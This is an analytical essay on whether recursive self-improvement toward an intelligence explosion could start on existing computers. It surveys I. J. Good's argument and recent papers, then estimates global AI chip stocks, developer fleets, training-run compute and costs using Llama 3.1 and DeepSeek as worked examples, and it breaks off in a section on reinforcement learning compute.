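# Could a Recursively Self-Improving AI Be Trained on Existing Computers? The Computing Power, Skilled Work and Time It Would Take

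## The claim and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Since the 1960s, some writers have argued that this process could quickly make machines more capable than people. A more recent version of the idea adds that researchers already have the necessary knowledge and data centres already have the chips. This version treats two questions as one. The first is whether a developer could train a frontier model, meaning a model about as capable as the best of its time, with what exists today. The second, which a yes to the first would not settle, is whether that model could then keep improving itself without more chips.

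### Good's argument

The argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

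He had sketched the idea three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). There the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from the lizard to a human baby would, he thought, cost many times as much, and going from there to a baby Newton only a small percentage more. People could then school the machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a successor that was "far more economical and larger". The word "larger" matters. Good's loop ran on new hardware as well as better design, so anybody who now says that today's chips suffice is claiming more than he did. (His dates were wrong. The essay has 1978 as a guess, and the later paper has "more probable than not" within the twentieth century.)

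Good's argument does not show that successive improvements would produce an explosion, because its premises do not establish how long each one would take. Suppose that each generation of machine is twice as good as the last. If every generation needs a year to design its successor, ability doubles every year, which is fast but steady. If the design time starts at a year and halves each round, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds 2, so infinitely many generations fit into two years. If each round takes longer than the one before, because the easy improvements have gone, progress slows down. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), arguing that the case for an explosion rests on growth assumptions with too little support. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), shows that growth can reach infinity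 in a finite time only if the time per generation falls rapidly towards zero, so this kind of growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. But he also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite, so ruling out infinite growth does not rule out very fast progress.

### The modern claim

Good wrote about machines in general, while Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write about the existing AI industry. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. In their account, AI systems add to the workforce that does AI research and development, and the larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge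 it again.

Some versions of this loop need new hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes AI that writes better software for AI, AI that designs better chips, and AI that (with robots) builds more chips. "Software" here covers training methods, data and every other improvement that does not come from more or better chips. The software loop has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes months and building a chip factory takes years. It is also the only one that could run entirely on existing computers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* assumes only ordinary software improvements that feed back into the research, with no sudden jump in ability.

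The other half of the claim is that present knowledge is enough. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, came close to saying this in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he wrote that the insights behind the company's models GPT-4 and o3 "will take us very far" and that the least likely part of the work was over. He did not say that present chips are enough. In the same essay he hoped that AI would help find better algorithms and perhaps new kinds of computing hardware, and he described the economic value of AI as driving an ever larger build-out of infrastructure. The idea that present chips are enough comes from the software loop, and adding it to Altman's view of knowledge makes a stronger claim than his.

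### How developers make a language model

Most of the AI systems in question are language models. A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed series of calculations that uses them to turn text into a prediction of what comes next.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, cut into fragments of a word or less. At each point the model predicts the next fragment, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough repetitions, the model writes fluently and has learned much of what the text contains.

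Reinforcement learning comes next, in which the model learns from success and failure. In the form most important for mathematics and programming, the developer sets problems whose answers a program can check, and the model makes many attempts. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the kind of text that led to right answers becomes more likely. The critic Eryk Salvaggio credits this method with much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics, but argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that strength on checkable tasks does not imply progress in the other abilities a self-improving system would need. Chan and colleagues are more hopeful about AI research, because an AI system can quickly test whether a change to another AI system helped. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is how much of research can be checked this way.

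Inference means running a trained model to get answers or work from it. An "AI researcher" is a copy of a model running inference on some chips, reading results and writing code. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of inference, since the model has to produce the attempts it learns from. Training, experiments, paying customers and AI researchers therefore compete for the same chips.

### How to count compute

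Compute means computing power, or the total number of calculations spent on a task. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (an addition or a multiplication, say) on decimal numbers. A training run has a size in FLOP and a chip has a speed in FLOP per second, much as a journey has a length and a car has a speed. The two connect as follows:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

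Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the run achieves. It stays below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For example, with invented round numbers, 10,000 chips that each have a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 10^7 seconds (a little under four months), perform 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Developers use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) that would have the same combined peak speed. A chip with twice the peak speed of an H100 counts as two. The conversion leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two data centres with the same count may train a model at different speeds.

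The final training run is the run that produces the released model. It is one part of research compute, which also includes the compute used for earlier experiments, for generating synthetic data (training material that models produce) and for training models that the developer never releases. An estimate of what a model "cost to train" can cover either the final training run alone or all of the research compute.

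Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to train a model to a given level of ability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the FLOP, efficiency has doubled, and the developer can either save money or train a better model on the same chips. If a model needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and a laboratory that uses the copies as researchers can double their number without buying more hardware. The self-improvement loop could therefore continue with a fixed number of chips.

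### Helping researchers and replacing them

AI can speed up AI research without causing explosive progress. Chan and colleagues mention an older, similar feedback loop, in which better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. A programmer works faster when a model writes the code for her experiment, but she still chooses the experiment, and the work stops when she goes home. Altman called the current situation a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI system that updates its own code with complete autonomy.

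A self-sustaining loop is recursive self-improvement strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips or human researchers. Davidson and colleagues define progress as accelerating when each step up in ability, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the last. They distinguish this from the one-off speed-up that automation brings. If a laboratory hands all its research to AI systems that work ten times as fast as its staff, the pace of research jumps. Whether it then keeps rising or falls back depends on the returns to research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Davidson and colleagues would call a large enough jump an intelligence explosion even if no further acceleration followed, so a forecast of an intelligence explosion is not necessarily a forecast of a self-sustaining loop.

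Salvaggio questions the word "self". When people leave the loop, some automatic signal has to replace their judgement of which changes are improvements, and the loop is only as good as that signal. Such a signal is easy to find for the speed of a program, but much harder to find for the choice of a research question. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they thought newer systems were probably getting close.

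### Five conditions

The claim that today's knowledge and today's chips are enough holds only if all of the following are true.

1. Enough chips exist, and a single project can get the use of them.
2. The project needs no undiscovered method. Its staff may refine what they know, but they cannot wait for an idea that nobody has had.
3. The project can hire enough people with the skills to do the work.
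4. The work fits a stated time. Without a deadline the claim says very little, because a small cluster can do a very large calculation if it has enough years.
5. The resulting system then improves itself without more chips, in a self-sustaining loop and not merely as a helpful tool.

The conditions about chips, methods, people and time determine whether someone can train a frontier model. A project could meet all of them and still produce only one more good model. The result would be explosive only if the model could improve itself, and the evidence about that is less direct because nobody has yet observed a self-sustaining loop of improvement. Chan and colleagues list what might stop such a loop: diminishing returns to research, shortages of compute for experiments or of data for training, tasks that resist automation, and processes such as long training runs that take time however clever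 the researchers are.

The conditions also trade against each other. Fewer chips mean a longer run. A more efficient method means fewer chips, but a project that counts on finding such a method before it starts has dropped the assumption that present knowledge is enough. (The AI system may of course discover new methods once it is running. The loop consists of that.)

### A small team or a leading laboratory

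The weak version of the claim is that a leading AI laboratory could train a recursively self-improving AI with its present data centres, staff and code. The strong version is that a small team could do it with few chips.

The strong version of the claim is an older scenario that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others used to discuss. As Byrnes (2025) recalls it in *Foom & Doom 1*, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute. Byrnes still expects something like this, but from a kind of AI that nobody has discovered yet, and he thinks language models will never reach that level. His position therefore doesn't support the claim that present knowledge is enough, although he does think very few chips would do.

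Evidence for the weak version of the claim does not show that the strong version is true. A company with vast data centres and thousands of employees might be able to start a self-sustaining loop even if thirty people with rented chips could not.

### Hardware overhang

Both versions draw on an older idea, that chips may accumulate before anyone finds the method that uses them well. *Hardware overhang* (2018), from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, defines an overhang as a situation in which large amounts of hardware can be switched to running powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists. Many copies of the first such system would then be running almost immediately. If the software instead arrives while the hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI is costly and stays rare for a while.

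Other writers use the phrase differently. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, emphasizes new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* says there is no agreed definition, and proposes that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. One commenter there distinguishes the overhang before anyone builds human-level AI from the overhang afterwards. The second kind, which a software-driven explosion needs, is the extra intelligence that such an AI could get from the same compute by improving its own software.

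Training itself leaves another kind of overhang. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to people who wanted to develop AI quickly to keep an idle stock of chips from building up. It argues in part that if building an AI takes more computing power than running it, the end of training frees a large amount of hardware, which can then run many copies. A laboratory that trains a frontier model would then already have some of the chips for an AI workforce, although it would also need them for its customers and its next experiments.

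The number of chips in the world does not by itself show that an overhang exists. According to a reply in the discussion under *Taboo "compute overhang"*, very little hardware would be enough to train human-level AI with arbitrarily good methods, so "enough chips exist" means nothing until somebody says which methods the project will use. The reply adds that the useful quantity is how much hardware a laboratory uses now and how much it could use if it wanted to, which may be far less than the world's supply.

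## How much computing power exists and who can use it

*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026 by the research organisation Epoch AI, put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI believes its count is the most complete one available to the public. At full load, the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption.

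A few months later, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) raised the figure to about 20 million sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips go into use one quarter after they are sold, or about 12 million if it takes two quarters.

According to Epoch AI, the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a digest of that finding, gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Growth now looks somewhat slower. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023. This rate applies to additions, but if it continues, the total will eventually grow at the same rate. Multiplying 20 million by 2.5 or 3 gives 50 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation,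 not a count, but it is plausible, since shipments of Google's own chips came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected 18 million at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later.

### How the count works

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they have sold, so the estimate starts from their financial accounts. According to the figures Epoch AI uses, Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products rose from $38.9 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2024 to $102.3 billion the following year. The researchers use what the company tells investors to help split this revenue between chip models, then divide by an estimated price for each. As a hypothetical example, $30 billion of sales at $30,000 a chip would mean a million chips. They then convert the totals into H100-equivalents.

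The upper end of most of the resulting intervals is about twice the lower end, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The Nvidia estimates are the most certain because the company has disclosed some shipments directly, while those for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain. The count covers only five chip designers, which makes it too low, but it also includes chips that are awaiting installation or have been retired, which makes it too high as a measure of what is running.

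### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the main owners because they rent nearly everything they use. Companies that own chips may also need them for work other than frontier models. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, but around half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, and some of the rest runs products such as search and advertising. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, probably had a little under half of Google's total.

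Analysts estimate how much computing power each developer uses from its electricity capacity and spending. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides each year's new capacity among chip models in proportion to Nvidia's sales, then divides by the power a server draws per chip. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. A second method divides OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by rental prices, which gives 1.64 million. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart (384,000 against 506,000), but the 2025 figure seems reasonably solid.

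Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has these estimates for the five leading US developers in December 2025:

| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
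| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's share of the chips then running is 10% to 15%, depending on how long installation takes. The five medians total about 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million.

Some rows are less reliable than others. Anthropic's is based on a power figure from a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. The memo put Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, while press reports put its cloud spending at only 42% of OpenAI's, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly why the two ratios differ. For DeepMind and Meta, the main unknown is how much of the parent company's computing power goes to the laboratory. The documentation calls its own estimate of Meta's split "pretty rough".

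All five rows are also out of date. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2. If OpenAI's fleet grows fourfold in 2026, as it did in both 2024 and 2025, it will reach about 7 million H100-equivalents.

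Users other than these five were therefore using more than half of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. They probably included smaller developers, firms that run freely downloadable models, and companies that run the recommendation systems for social media. By May 2026 the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, which is hard to reconcile with a large stock of unused hardware. If there is a hardware overhang, it consists of chips already in use, and a project that wants them has to outbid their current users.

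### The largest sites

A training run needs chips that can work together, so the size of the largest single site matters as well as a company's total. In late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, as the largest, with about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. The next largest were OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (1,019,000), the New Carlisle site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic (818,000), Meta's Prometheus (770,000) and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta (769,000), which OpenAI also uses. Colossus 2 alone had about 85% of the capacity that OpenAI's entire fleet had eleven months earlier. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

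These numbers come from satellite pictures, building permits and company statements. When the chips in a building aren't publicly known, the analysts estimate its power from the visible cooling equipment. About 80% of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). In early November, that ranking still had New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2 on power, so the order at the top can change within weeks.

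### Chinese developers

Customs records and production data suggest that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, compared with 72% in the United States. Ten per cent of the 20 million total is 2 million, so at the end of 2025 all the companies and agencies in China together had roughly as much compute as OpenAI.

The biggest Chinese sites are also much smaller. Alibaba's Zhangbei site had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 and projects 141,000 for early 2028.

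Such figures may understate the computing power that Chinese developers can use. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the companies disclose little. Chinese firms can also rent chips in data centres abroad, which US export rules generally permit, and Epoch AI leaves that compute out of its estimate of smuggled chips. However, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of rated computing power, and its chips may perform worse in practice than their ratings suggest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

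### What one fleet could do in ninety days

Suppose that OpenAI had stopped everything else at the end of 2025 and put its whole fleet to work on a single training run. Take 1.7 million H100-equivalents at about 10^15 FLOP per second each, 35% utilisation and 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

1.7 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP

Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual estimate. The largest training run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI estimates. The imaginary run would be about 230 times the size of GPT-4's and 9 times the size of Grok 4's. The fleet could repeat GPT-4's training in under ten hours and Grok 4's in under ten days.

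This calculation uses the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, where each number takes up 16 binary digits. Leading laboratories now widely train in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but has about twice the peak speed. A developer that trained entirely in 8-bit at the same utilisation could therefore roughly double the result. Apart from that, the result is an upper bound, and what developers can achieve in practice is well below it.

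OpenAI's chips are spread across many sites. The largest it used at the end of 2025 was Fairwater Atlanta, which had about 370,000 H100-equivalents and which it shared with Microsoft. Running for 90 days on the same assumptions, the whole site would perform about 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP. That is less than a quarter of the figure for the fleet, but still twice the compute used to train Grok 4.

Most of the chips are also used for other work. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, mainly for its customers, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company that switched off its products for three months to train a model would lose the income that pays for the chips.

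Slow links between chips also lower utilisation. Chips at the same site may not have fast connections, since its buildings may not share a network and the operator may divide the chips among several users. Meta's record suggests that a training run can use far fewer chips than a company has in one cluster. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 and said it would train frontier models there, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 chips.

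### How many organisations have enough chips

By the same formula, a run the size of Grok 4's, finished in 90 days at 35% utilisation, needs about 184,000 H100-equivalents. All five US developers in the table had more than three times that many at the end of 2025, and by the middle of 2026 each could use at least one site with more than that many. These five organisations therefore already have enough chips to start such a run.

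A more generous count includes about eight developers. Microsoft and Amazon own large enough sites, but they would have to take capacity back from OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders also know little about the scale of Microsoft's and Amazon's own frontier work. Alibaba could do the calculation at Zhangbei in a little over four months if the whole site had fast links, ran nothing else and reached the same utilisation. Other Chinese developers might be able to do it by renting chips abroad.

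But Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Laboratories no longer publish the size of their runs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trend has held. If a frontier run is now five times as large as Grok 4's, it needs about 920,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. Only Colossus 2 and Abilene have that many in one place. New Carlisle, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta would need 100 to 110 days. Google's compute is spread over many medium-sized sites, so it would probably have to link several of them. The same five organisations could still carry out a run of this size, but each would have to commit its biggest site, or several smaller ones, to one model for about three months.

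A newcomer would have to rent computing power. SpaceX has agreed to rent about 280,000 H100-equivalents to Google for $920 million a month, and it has a $150 million-a-month contract with the start-up Reflection AI. If Reflection pays the same price per chip, it gets about 46,000 H100-equivalents. On the assumptions above, that many could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in two weeks and one the size of Grok 4's in about a year.

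## What one frontier training run takes

Outsiders estimated the size of Grok 4's training run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, is the best detailed record of a large run. It covers the data, chips, breakdowns and total compute for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 and judged about as good as GPT-4. The model is now far behind the frontier, but the first stage of a training run still works in much the same way.

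### Data and model size

The work starts with text, which developers count in tokens, the fragments that a language model predicts. Meta took much of its text from the web. It extracted the text from the pages, removed duplicate pages, near-identical documents and repeated lines, then filtered for quality. For part of the filtering, Meta used an older model, Llama 2, to label a set of documents, and trained much smaller and faster models on those labels to classify the rest. About half of the final mixture was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens.

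The developer also has to decide how large the model should be. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to be trained on less text. Meta trained a series of small models, with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, and noted which size predicted unseen text best at each budget. The best sizes lay close to a simple curve. Meta extended the curve to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 4,000 times its largest trial budget, where it indicated a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta chose 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The exact choice mattered little, because at large budgets models of similar sizes do almost as well. Meta also used the small trials and its earlier Llama 2 models to forecast the finished model's score on a test of school science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

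### Splitting the model over thousands of chips

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold Llama 3.1 405B. The model's parameters alone fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training needs several more numbers for each parameter. Meta divided the calculations inside each layer among the eight chips of one server, which have the fastest links to each other. It divided the model's 126 layers among 16 such groups, and the text passed through the groups in order. One copy of the model therefore took 8 × 16 = 128 chips. Meta ran 128 copies side by side on different text and combined their results after every step, using 16,384 chips in all. For the last part of pre-training, when the model learned to handle very long documents, Meta also cut each document into pieces and spread these over 16 sets of chips.

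For most of the run, each step covered 16 million tokens. At the speed Meta reported, a step would have taken about six seconds, and the whole run about a million steps. All the chips have to finish a step before the next one begins, so one slow chip can delay thousands of others. Meta measured 43% utilisation on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384. To reach those figures, it had to divide the work to suit its network, because the links between distant parts of the cluster had much less capacity than those between neighbours. The chips also ran 1–2% slower around midday because the data centre was warmer.

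### Failures and restarts

Over one 54-day period, Meta logged 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the data and settings. The other 419 were unexpected, one every three hours or so:

| Cause | Interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU (the AI chip itself) | 148 |
| GPU's main memory | 72 |
| Software bug | 54 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance of a server | 32 |
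| Other GPU faults | 48 |
| Everything else | 30 |

GPU faults caused 268 of the 419 interruptions, or 64%. (Meta gives 58.7%, but one of its percentages doesn't match its own count.) The individual chips were fairly reliable. At this rate, a single chip would cause an interruption about once in nine years, but with 16,384 chips, there was one about every five hours.

To limit the damage from failures, the system regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which training can resume. Saving pauses the chips, but saving less often means losing more work at each failure. If a run saves once an hour, each failure wastes half an hour of work on average, and with a failure every three hours, a sixth of all the work is lost. Meta did better, with useful training taking up more than 90% of the elapsed time, so each interruption wasted less than about 17 minutes on average, including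 the restart. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times.

At the same failure rate per chip, larger clusters are interrupted more often. The 184,000 H100s that could repeat Grok 4's training in 90 days would suffer an unexpected interruption about every 17 minutes. A run that lost that much time to each one would make almost no progress. Companies that train at this scale must have more reliable chips, faster recovery or ways to carry on without the failed parts, and a newcomer would need the same.

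### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

A simple rule gives the compute for pre-training:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. In a "dense" model such as Llama 3.1 405B, that means all of them. To make a prediction, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition with each active parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B:

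6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is the total Meta published. The rule leaves out some of the computation, mainly the comparisons the model makes between tokens in the same text. Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for training the model on one sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the rule gives.

A chip-hour is one chip running for an hour. An H100's peak speed is 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but Meta reported 400 × 10^12 per chip on the full cluster. At the reported speed, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 26 million chip-hours, or 67 days on 16,384 chips.

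Meta reports 30.84 million chip-hours for this model, equivalent to 78 days on the full cluster. The calculation is about 15% too low. Interruptions explain part of the gap, and the operations the rule omits probably explain most of the rest. Utilisation over the reported hours was 35%, so 35% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run project and 41% is too optimistic. Reaching 35% also took Meta's engineers a good deal of work.

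### From FLOP to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a newsletter article for Epoch AI, use this formula for the cost of a run:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. The estimate assumes pre-training on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, at 15% to 35% utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. H800s have the same peak speed as H100s but slower links, so the utilisation range is lower than the one Epoch AI normally uses.

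At 35% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, training Llama 3.1 405B takes about 30 million chip-hours and costs $61 million. The same training run would cost $46 million at 35% and $1.50, or $213 million at 15% and $3.00. Most of this uncertainty disappears once a developer publishes its chip-hours, because only the price is still unknown. For Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the formula gives about $800 million at 35% and $2. Epoch AI puts the cost at around $500 million, perhaps because a company with its own chips pays less per hour than one that rents.

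### DeepSeek-V3 and its six million dollars

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and said its full training had cost $5.576 million. Many people took this to mean that a model close to the frontier could be made for under $6 million.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and for each token the model picks a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives:

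6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The run used 2,048 H800 chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days, and the later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would cost $5.576 million.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares these hours with the 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better, and takes the difference as evidence that better methods could keep raising ability even if the supply of compute stopped growing. It also notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. By the rule, nearly all of the saving in hours comes from using fewer parameters per token, since Llama 3.1 405B has 11 times as many active parameters, saw about the same amount of text, and took 11 times as many chip-hours to train. An independent calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling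 Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported number. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek's account is true, but the reported hours wouldn't require a secret method. The same calculation puts the cost at $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, mostly because it assumes a lower price per chip-hour.

The $5.576 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said that it left out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and treats the chips as rented by the hour. Buying all 2,048 chips at a hypothetical $30,000 each would cost about $61 million. DeepSeek-V3 also learned some of its reasoning from one of the company's R1 models, and the published costs do not list a cost for training that model. They list only 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000, for all the training done after pre-training.

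### What developers have disclosed since

Few developers now publish as much as Meta did. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documents for 41 releases of openly downloadable models against 24 questions about pre-training. Only two releases met the standard for reporting the compute of the final run, though some others gave chip-hours without enough explanation. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 out of 24 for its early models to 5 for V3 and 3 for V4-Flash, a 2026 release.

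The amount of text is easier to find, since 37 of the 41 releases disclosed it. The amount of text and the number of active parameters are enough to estimate the FLOP. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its next generation of models, gives both for V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. The table adds three 2025 models from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. The FLOP figures come from the rule of six. DeepSeek-V4's chip-hours are estimates that assume the same speed per chip as in DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

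| Model (year) | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.8 million, on up to 16,384 H100s |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 million, on 2,048 H800s |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 5 billion | not given | – | 2.1 million, on H100s |
| Apertus-70B (2025) | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | about 6 million, on 4,096 H200s |
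| Olmo 3.1 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | about 1.4 million, on 1,024 H100s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.0 million (estimate) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 7.9 million (estimate) |

Token counts are not quite comparable between models, because each developer splits text differently. Another new model was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, some of which span several words. According to its report, *Motif 3* (2026), the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the other methods compared. The developer's own count is the right one for the FLOP rule, but it can understate how much text the model was trained on.

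A model can come fairly close to the frontier with a pre-training run that is small by the standards of the largest American companies. By the rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's, but only about half as much as GPT-4's and a fiftieth as much as Grok 4's. At 35% utilisation, 3,600 H100s could do it in 90 days. Yet DeepSeek places the model only three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests. That is the developer's own judgement, based on benchmarks, and the compute estimate leaves out post-training and all the experiments.

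The run was also difficult. DeepSeek-V3 had trained without serious trouble, but V4's prediction error repeatedly jumped, and going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only for a while. The staff traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the mechanism for choosing experts seemed to make worse. They found two effective remedies, updating that mechanism out of lockstep with the rest of the model and suppressing the extreme values directly. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why they work. A project that plans to rely on existing knowledge should expect problems like this one, which the published recipe for V3 didn't cover. The remedies are public now, but the next model may have a new problem.

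### How reinforcement learning changes the sum

The rule of six covers pre-training. In reinforcement learning, generating an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, even if the developer later discards the attempt. Training on an attempt takes about 6 more.

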